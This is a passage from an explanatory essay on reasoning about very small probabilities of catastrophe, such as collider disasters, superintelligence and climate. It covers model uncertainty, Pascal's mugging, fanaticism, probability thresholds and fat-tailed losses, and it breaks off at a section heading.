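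Checking a proof by computer removes nearly all the risk of a faulty calculation, but it can't show that the theorem means what people take it to mean. In the same project, an AI audit found mistakes in the researchers' translations of theorems from 11 of the 50 papers, after people had reviewed those translations. A repository of 3,604 translated statements has needed 511 corrections of this kind. Translation is harder for an impossibility proof about superintelligence, because somebody has to express "greatly outperforms people" in mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues had the same trouble with human behaviour.

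### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb some of them while forming and explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

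That calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

$$1 - 0.9999^{30} \approx 0.3\%$$

or more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety case for the collider contained a flaw. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that earlier work had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, even though people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. Another group of physicists had given a bound of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it "a comfortable margin of error", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their analysis, they changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

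The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes created by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If it were both stable and uncharged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would have destroyed old stars astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk.

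Ord and colleagues asked what it would take to justify switching the machine on. Suppose that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Suppose also that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, a figure they considered generous. The chance of disaster if there were a flaw would then have to be below

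$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{-7}}{10^{-4}} = 0.15\%$$

They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* puts the chance of an error in the safety assessment much higher, at about one in ten or one in a hundred, which would make the requirement at least a hundred times stricter.

The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, though Tegmark and Bostrom's point limits how much anyone can infer from that. The 0.15% is the number most open to dispute. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument failed. But a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the reasoning about accelerators, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. Since nobody had evidence that colliders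 destroy planets, a figure well below 0.15% seems defensible.

Some people objected that this kind of reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

### An impossibility proof that is 95% likely to be sound

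Now suppose that somebody publishes an argument that superintelligence is impossible, and that a careful reader thinks it 95% likely to be sound. (This would be generous for any argument published so far.) If it is sound, the chance of superintelligence is zero. If it is unsound, suppose the reader would give superintelligence a 10% chance. The reader's credence should then be

$$0 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$$

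One chance in 200 is low, but it is a long way from impossible. The result depends heavily on the 10%, however, as other values show:

| Chance of superintelligence if the argument is unsound | Chance that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% |

The remaining chance can never exceed 5%, the chance that the argument is unsound. It can take almost any value below that, and the formula doesn't determine which row of the table to use. That choice depends on the evidence that would be left if the argument failed. There was hardly any for a collider disaster, but for superintelligence there is the human brain, the room that physics leaves for more computation, and the recent progress of machines. A reader who finds that evidence persuasive would choose a row near the bottom of the table, and one who thinks current methods are a dead end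 may choose a row near the top.

New evidence for superintelligence also lowers the chance that the argument is sound. Suppose that machines overtake the best people in one field after another, and that this is ten times as likely if superintelligence is coming as if it isn't. The reader who started at 0.5% should move to about 4.8%. Their confidence in the argument should fall from 95% to about 91%, even if they haven't found the mistake. The same reasoning applies to arguments that something is possible, as when an engineer sees an apparently flawless design for a perpetual motion machine and concludes that it contains a mistake somewhere.

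A second argument that superintelligence is impossible would reduce the remaining chance if its soundness were independent of the first argument's. If two independent arguments are each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If superintelligence has a 10% chance when both fail, its overall probability is 0.025%. But arguments often share a weakness. Most of the published ones require a machine either to be perfect or to resemble a person, and anyone who rejects those requirements can reject several of the arguments at once.

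### One model with 1% credence

In October 2025 Richard Chappell used model uncertainty to argue about how much is at stake in a decision. His post, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), defends longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Chappell starts from a person who has 99% credence in models on which the stakes are low, and 1% in a model on which they are extremely high. For example, a project might save 100 lives if the low-stakes models are right and a billion if the high-stakes model is right. Its expected value is

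$$0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 10^9 \approx 10 \text{ million lives}$$

Almost all of this expected value comes from the model the person thinks is probably wrong. Even if they raised their credence in the low-stakes models to 99.9%, the expected value would still be about a million lives. Chappell concludes that to establish low expected stakes, a critic has to show that the high-stakes model is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". The one exception he allows is an equally credible model on which the project does comparable harm, which would cancel the benefit.

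One of Chappell's targets was an earlier paper by David Thorstad about existential risk. Thorstad had pointed out that pessimism about the risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would complete only four more centuries on average after surviving this one, so saving it now would gain relatively little. The gain is enormous only if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad argued that this is probably false. Chappell replied that even a 1% chance of such a future would make the expected stakes very high.

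### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad answered in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The gambit is to defend a doubtful claim by saying that it deserves some nontrivial probability, without offering substantial new evidence for it.

Thorstad begins with the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, since even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes all believers not called Carol. Thorstad says that anyone can play this "naming game" about the future too. His "time of carols" hypothesis says that everybody in the future will be tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols. The sensible response is to argue that this is wildly implausible, not to invent an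 equally cheerful future to balance it. Supporters of the time of perils therefore also have to argue that their hypothesis is plausible.

Thorstad then argues that most specific claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities. Claims that exclude one another have to share a total probability of 1, so if there are a million of them, their average probability cannot be more than one in a million. He would readily give the time of carols less than $10^{-100}$. The versions of the time of perils that support the largest estimates of value combine several strong claims:

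- The risk of existential catastrophe is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

Thorstad does not find it obvious that the whole package deserves a probability near 1%, or even near $10^{-15}$.

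A commenter on Chappell's post had tried a similar objection and then withdrawn it, after noticing that the risk could fall quite slowly and still allow a very long future. Suppose that, from the second century on, the chance of extinction in century $N$ is $1/N$ for a species that gets that far. The chance of lasting at least $N$ centuries is then

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}$$

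and the expected number of centuries is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots$, which has no upper limit. But this sum grows extremely slowly. If humanity can last at most a billion years, or ten million centuries, it comes to only about 17 centuries. So the commenter gave up too soon. With a steady population, an enormous expected future does require the risk to fall faster than this, and Thorstad is right that supporters need to argue for it.

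His last point is that the effects of small concessions multiply. Someone may ask us to grant a 1% chance that the time of perils is real, another 1% for a huge future population, and another for a controversial theory of how to make decisions. Three such concessions divide the expected value by a million, and five divide it by ten billion. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes" because he hopes that a series of objections will remove the enormous advantage claimed for longtermist projects, even if no single objection does. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. If the same facts would make several of the claims true, the later probabilities are higher and the expected value falls by less.

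Some longtermists consider future populations so large that even a small chance of one gives a huge expected value. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future of $10^{52}$ happy people and so expects $10^{48}$. But Thorstad disputes this kind of probability. A person who picks 0.01% because it sounds small hasn't shown that the true figure is not $10^{-40}$.

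### Who bears the burden of proof?

Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that he did not think the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that he had already allowed for cases in which an opposite possibility cancels the stakes. He also denied having argued for a probability of 1%, which he had used as an illustration. His point was that a critic can't settle the expected value by finding the most likely model and ignoring the rest.

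Chappell argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the other person's mind, because people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Thorstad finds a long safe future implausible, while Chappell finds it just as implausible to be almost certain that no such future is possible. In Chappell's view, neither of them can treat his own starting point as the default and demand extensive arguments from the other.

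Thorstad answered that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He leaves his personal probabilities out of his papers because he doesn't think he has adequately justified any particular figure. This is a reasonable policy for a philosopher, but it means that readers can't infer that the probability is negligible just because the arguments are inconclusive. An expected-value argument for ignoring the far future requires the probability to be negligible.

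Chappell is right about that step, and right that neither side's priors win by default, but Thorstad is right that a nontrivial probability still needs support. Thorstad's case is also stronger against very detailed predictions, because when many of them compete, most must be improbable, whoever bears the burden of proof. This argument is weaker against broad predictions. David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that risk could become high and then low in many different ways, and that people will want to bring this about because they generally don't want humanity to die out. The prediction of a million years of carols lacks this support, because nobody has a comparable motive to arrange it.

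### What applies to superintelligence itself

Much of the dispute, including the time of perils hypothesis and the estimate of $10^{52}$ future people, concerns how good a long future would be and has no bearing on whether superintelligence will exist. Someone who cares only about the eight billion people alive today can reject both claims and still worry that a machine might kill them.

The naming game applies to superintelligence in one respect. Describing a catastrophic machine, however vividly, is no evidence that anyone will build one, and a machine that prevents a catastrophe is just as easy to describe. But unlike the time of carols, the possibility of superintelligence is also supported by evidence.

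Thorstad's point about specific claims is a good reason to distrust detailed stories. A forecast that a certain company will build superintelligence in March 2031, and that the machine will then become a thousand times more intelligent within eighteen months, is one of a vast number of possible forecasts and should get a tiny probability. But the claim that some machine will one day greatly outperform people in most domains covers a huge range of such stories. Its probability is the sum of theirs, so it can be likely even if each story is very unlikely.

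*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives Thorstad's view that prolonged exponential or faster growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that deserves very low credence until people provide many excellent reasons to believe it. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics of the hypothesis, separates a strong version from a weak one and argues that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. If that is right, a successful argument against the fastest growth would still leave much of the concern in place.

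The danger from superintelligence requires more claims than its existence, so the multiplication of small probabilities matters more there. Thorstad also doubts that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can reduce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving this century, that it would then have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a safety programme would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. The chance that the programme saves humanity is

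$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.03\%$$

A sceptic could reasonably lower all these numbers, but would have to lower them a great deal to reach the probabilities Thorstad gives to the time of carols.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how much confidence a person needs to dismiss superintelligence. Suppose they would put its chance at 10% without an impossibility argument. To lower that to one in a million because of the argument, they need to be 99.999% sure that the argument is sound. Many experts supported the exponential time hypothesis for more than twenty years, but nobody should have been that sure of it.

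Model uncertainty therefore rules out confidently dismissing superintelligence unless a person also has strong independent reasons to think it very unlikely. It doesn't determine what probability they should assign, because "You can't be certain that the argument is sound" is an equally good reply to someone whose final figure is 0.01%, 1% or 20%.

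## Is there a chance of catastrophe too small to act on?

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion still has to decide whether to act on it. If they maximise expected value, they can never ignore a possibility merely because it is improbable, since a large enough gain or loss makes up for any probability above zero, however small. The philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates the problem with three charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. The first will certainly save one life. The second has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten on average and seems the better choice. The third has a $10^{-26}$ chance of saving $10^{27}$ people, so it also saves ten on average, but choosing it over the first means letting someone die and almost certainly saving no one.

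### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money in it. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks the chance of getting back ten times that amount is perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has that much money.

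The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep any promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal's expected gain is

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99 \text{ happy days}$$

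Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

His first reaction was better. Bigger promises are usually less credible, and if his credence had kept falling in proportion to the size of the promise, the mugger could not have gained anything by promising more. He could also have replied that another stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel, as they do for the dropped pencil. Both replies work against a mugger who offers no evidence. They are less useful when there is real evidence for a small probability, as there is for an asteroid impact, so philosophers have looked for a general rule.

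### The devil's offers

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, can outweigh a sure benefit if the outcome is good enough. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that this view is hard to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%.

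| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | $10^{1000}$ | 37% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10000}$ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | $10^{50000}$ | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Each trade looks like an obvious improvement, because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If they had stopped after ten trades, they would have had a 99% chance of ten billion years.

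The paradox does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that a big enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Then for any sure payoff, there is a better prospect with a slightly lower probability and a larger payoff, and the same step can be repeated from there. If each step lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value, about 13,800 steps lead from certainty to one in a million, and more steps can bring it below any given probability above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, the last prospect, a minute chance of something vast, is better than the sure payoff.

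Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Rejecting it requires giving up one of the two assumptions. They use the word "timidity" for giving up the assumption about payoffs. A timid person reaches a point where no increase in the payoff, however large, would justify a slightly higher risk of losing it.

The alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside. The obvious problem is that a person with such preferences would pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back, and the devil could start over.

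### A ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer took this view of money. He wrote that an enormous prize would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins. An upper limit would also stop the devil's trades. If a million happy years already had 99.95% of the maximum value a life could have, no number of extra years could make up for a further 0.1% drop in probability.

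A limit is plausible for money and perhaps for the length of one life. It is less plausible for the number of people saved, and even less plausible for suffering, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many came before it.

Beckstead and Thomas make the point with a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine will save 1,000 people. A timid person might say that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose the machine is replaced with one that saves 10,000 people but has a 1% chance of malfunctioning, in which case it saves 999. That is surely better. The next replacement saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such replacements, the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. A person who welcomed every replacement has to prefer this to the original,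 and so can't be timid about this choice.

A ceiling on the total value of the world also has the strange result that the value of helping people here depends on distant events. If a great many wonderful lives had already taken place in remote galaxies, the total might be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people here from extreme poverty would add almost no value. Kosonen notes that if the ceiling is very high, a person may still have to make choices that look fanatical.

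### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and later writers proposed specific thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, according to the mortality tables of the time, and a healthy man of that age ignores it. The Marquis de Condorcet used similar reasoning to arrive at 1 in 144,768, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, rounds Condorcet's threshold to 1 in 100,000 and gives 1 in 1 million for the mathematician Émile Borel and 1 in 2 quadrillion for the philosopher Bradley Monton.

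Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake, because those who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". According to Kosonen, Monton thinks people may, within reason, set their own threshold. The paper therefore opposes fanaticism, although Thorstad calls it a defence of that view.

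Under Monton's threshold, Pascal could refuse to hand over his wallet, but only by a small margin. His credence that the mugger would deliver was $10^{-16}$, a fifth of the threshold. He thought it ten times as likely that the mugger had magical powers. If he had assigned that probability, which is twice the threshold, to the mugger delivering, he would have had to take the offer seriously.

Condorcet had a deeper reason to hesitate about expected value. He explained in *Probabilité*, an encyclopedia article of 1785, that the rule makes a wager fair only in the sense that gains and losses tend to balance over many repetitions. A prudent person may decline terms that are fair by this standard when an agreement is important and will not be repeated. With a one in 10 quadrillion chance, gains and losses will never balance out in anyone's lifetime. But people face many unrelated small risks,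 and these do add up, so someone who ignored them all would probably come to harm.

Thresholds have a serious technical flaw, because whether a risk falls below one depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $8 \times 10^{67}$, yet one of these orders is bound to occur. Similarly, a 1% risk of catastrophe over a century is a risk of about 1 in 5 billion in any one minute. Three of the four thresholds above would allow people to ignore the danger in every minute, and so for the whole century. Kosonen calls it mad to ignore a high overall risk for this reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith replies that the right threshold can differ from one decision to the next, which avoids the absurdity but leaves people without a number to use.

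A more careful version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks all possible results of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. This solves the problem with the minutes, because the ranking depends on how good or bad a result is, not on how finely someone describes it. It probably wouldn't require ignoring human extinction either, because, as Kosonen points out, extinction is not at the extreme end of the ranking if the total probability of even worse results is high enough.

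However, someone could exploit a person who follows tail discounting by getting them to pay for things they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to choices much like a fanatic's or to circular preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different justification. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes, and that this can be a good reason to round those probabilities down to zero. Pascal certainly had no evidence that could distinguish $10^{-16}$ from $10^{-20}$. But such evidence can't distinguish $10^{-16}$ from $10^{-12}$ either, so coarse evidence alone doesn't show that people should round down rather than up.

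### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the conclusion that others are trying to avoid. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022, and Kosonen sets out a simplified form of one of Wilkinson's arguments. The logic is easiest to see with a moderate gamble. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 19% chance of creating ten. On a distant planet that you cannot affect, there is a 19% chance of no happy lives and a 9% chance of each number from one to nine. Your gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has none.

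Now add up the lives in both places:

| Your choice | 19% chance of | 9% chance of each of these totals |
|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 1 | 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 |
| The gamble | 10 | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 |

Whichever you choose, the total will be at least one. For every number from two to ten, the gamble is 10 percentage points more likely to give a total of at least that number. Almost everyone agrees that an option with this advantage, known as stochastic dominance, is better. So the gamble is better once the planet is included. If lives you cannot affect should not influence your choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet.

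The same construction works for a chance just over one in a million of creating a million lives, and for chances as small as you like. To reject the argument, you have to say either that an option can be worse than another it dominates, or that what you ought to do on Earth depends on a planet you will never reach.

Fanatics have problems of their own, which appear in the St. Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes $n$ tosses, the player wins a prize worth $2^n$. The expected value is

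$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

which is infinite, so a fanatic would rather play than accept any finite prize. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for a slightly better game that always pays one unit more. Whatever the ticket turns out to be worth, it will be a finite amount, and the fanatic will then pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh St. Petersburg game. Because they can see this coming, they will pay $50 beforehand for an arrangement that stops them from trading. They have paid to keep a ticket that was already theirs.

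This trick needs a game with no limit on its prizes, and it isn't clear how much such games show about choices with a finite number of outcomes. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive. Beckstead and Thomas add that people who can't decide between the theories will act recklessly if they weigh them by expected value. Even a slight credence in recklessness is enough, because the reckless theory attaches so much more value to the long shot.

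### Is AI risk a long shot?

This matters for AI only if the chances involved are minute. Most estimates of the chance of catastrophe are not that small. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for extinction by AI this century were 0.38% and 3%, both far above any of the thresholds. But a person deciding whether to act needs to know the chance that the action would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

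Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, say in a passage Thorstad quotes that it is plausible to give at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. This figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Counting only extinction, if the risk is 3%, the money has to prevent one in 3,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the risk is 0.38%, it has to prevent one in 380. A sceptic may well doubt that anyone knows how to do even that for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

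Greaves and MacAskill argue that it is not fanatical to spend money on a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They argue that the spending would have at least ten times that chance of preventing a catastrophe.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, objects that wearing a seat belt is part of a policy for reducing a much larger overall risk. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is around 1 in 100. Wearing a seat belt also takes almost no effort, so the case for doing it doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices whenever there is a one in a million chance of a huge benefit. This criticism is fair, but asteroids are a better comparison. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing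 impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and observes that most people are glad someone is working on it. Nobody watches for such asteroids as part of a habit that proves useful several times in a lifetime. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* does grant that different rules might apply to chances like $10^{-60}$.

### One donor and a whole society

The result changes when one person acts alone. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation has a millionth of the effect of $1 billion, which makes its chance of averting the catastrophe 1 in 100 billion. Here is how the two chances compare with the proposed thresholds:

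| Threshold | Chance below which to ignore | $1 billion (1 in 100,000) | $1,000 (1 in 100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | ignore | ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | act | ignore |
| Borel | 1 in 1 million | act | ignore |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | act | act |

Monton's threshold is so low that, on these figures, only a gift of less than five cents would fall below it. Under Condorcet's or Borel's threshold, the donor should ignore the chance, but a government spending $1 billion should not.

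Kosonen thinks this is the strongest argument from small probabilities against working on existential risk, but that it has the same flaw as any rule based only on one person's effect. In a made-up example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and 100,000 defence stations each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting it. If all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. If each operator applies Buffon's threshold, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth. A sensible rule has to take account of what other people in the same position could do, so the donor can't dismiss the donation just because it is small. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, similarly compares work on such risks with voting, where one person is also unlikely to change the result.

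Some long shots aren't worth taking even when we consider them as a group. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who tries to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal by arguing that humanity's future is enormous and that an everyday action has a minute chance of affecting it. There is no reason to think that a million free pints would make humanity noticeably safer, whereas the defence stations would almost certainly succeed together. Whether AI safety work resembles the stations or the pints depends on whether a large programme of it would do any good.

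### When the far future decides

Longtermists usually count future people as well as those alive today, and the stakes they describe are large enough to raise the problem again. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) examined whether the far future, which he took to begin a thousand years from now, still dominates the calculation given how hard it is to predict. He assumed that people should maximise expected value and that value is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On questions of fact, he leaned towards assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

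He considered actions that put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an action has great value only if the better state lasts and the worse one would have lasted too. Preventing extinction meets the second condition about as well as anything could. But if humanity avoids extinction this century and dies out in the next, the benefit is short-lived.

In one of Tarsney's models, humanity eventually settles other star systems, and in the other it stays on Earth and stops growing. In the first, settlers spread in all directions, so the volume of space they reach grows with the cube of time and would be a billion times larger after a million years of expansion than after a thousand. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, but if someone gives the first even a small probability, it contributes a huge share of the expected value.

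Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism holds up well for people willing to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. It is less secure for everyone else, because on some plausible views of the world, much of its advantage over helping people in the near term comes from such chances. To support longtermism, a person who rejects fanaticism therefore needs to defend more optimistic factual claims, for example about how long an improvement would last. Thorstad's objection to repeated concessions applies here too, and he thinks the chance of the best scenarios can easily fall below even Monton's threshold.

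The argument for reducing AI risk can be made without those scenarios. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it saves 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of $12,500 each. That calculation involves neither an astronomical payoff nor a minuscule probability. But the result depends heavily on Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is a thousand times lower, the same $1 billion saves 80 lives on average, at $12.5 million each. That is close to what American transport officials will spend to prevent one death, but many times what the best global health charities need to save a life.

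## What changes when the odds are unknown or the losses have a fat tail?

The calculations so far gave each catastrophe one probability and one size. But hazards such as wars, earthquakes and epidemics vary in size, and an expected value has to average over all the possible sizes. For some hazards, a few enormous events account for most of that average, and past events are a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

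### Why past averages mislead

A probability distribution has a fat tail if its extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare people's wealth, which has a fat tail, with their weight, which has thin tails. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined, but nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

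The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose an insurer counts only losses of at least $1 million. The chance that a loss exceeds $x$ million dollars is then

$$P(X > x) = x^{-a}$$

and a smaller $a$ means a fatter tail. As long as $a$ is above 1, the worst 1% of events make up a share $0.01^{1-1/a}$ of the total loss. That is about 5% when $a$ is 3, but about 66% when $a$ is 1.1. When $a$ is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

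Now suppose that $a$ is 1.1 and the insurer has a record of 50 losses. The true average is $11 million. But there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 comes from the worst 1%, and in that case the record's expected average is only about $3.8 million. Premiums based on that record would be far too low. If $a$ were 3, the same gap would hardly matter, since the expected average would be $1.44 million and the true average $1.5 million.

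Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Economic data had been so steady since the 1980s that economists called the period "the great moderation", and people who relied on those data were badly misled. If losses from AI have a fat tail, many years with only minor accidents are likewise weak evidence about the worst accidents.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The insurer's problem gets worse if nobody knows how fat the tail is. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a problem of this kind, with climate change as his main example, and called his result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008).

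It starts with a common way of valuing consumption. Let $C$ be future consumption per person as a multiple of today's. Its value to people, or utility, is

$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ measures how much people dislike risk. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value, which makes the utility $-1/C$. Each halving of consumption then does twice as much harm as the one before, with no limit as consumption approaches zero.

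Next, suppose that the logarithm of $C$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that people know its spread. Terrible outcomes are possible, but their probability falls fast enough as they get worse that the expected loss is finite.

In practice people have to estimate the spread, and uncertainty about the estimate fattens the tail. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 3. If it is 1, the chance of a result at least five units below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Allowing for both possibilities, the chance is about 1 in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3.

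Weitzman lets the spread take any positive value, with very large ones increasingly improbable, and assumes that people learn about it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution. For very bad outcomes, the probability density now shrinks like $|y|^{-m}$, where $y$ is the logarithm of $C$ and $m$ grows with the amount of data, while the harm grows like $e^{(\eta-1)|y|}$. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so if $\eta$ is above 1, the expected loss is infinite. More data can postpone the point at which the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, but no finite amount of data can prevent the expected loss from being infinite.

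Weitzman made the expected loss finite by putting a floor under consumption, below which society dies. So he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. But the result depends on how much people value survival. Studies of individuals suggest that a life is worth roughly 100 times consumption per person, and Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher. In his example the figure is 1,000, $\eta$ is 2, and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The table adds two other values, calculated with the same formula.

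| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption per person | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Human extinction is a natural place to put the floor, although permanent misery for everyone might be worse. A floor removes the infinity, but the sum worth paying still depends on a value nobody knows how to measure.

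### Nordhaus's reply

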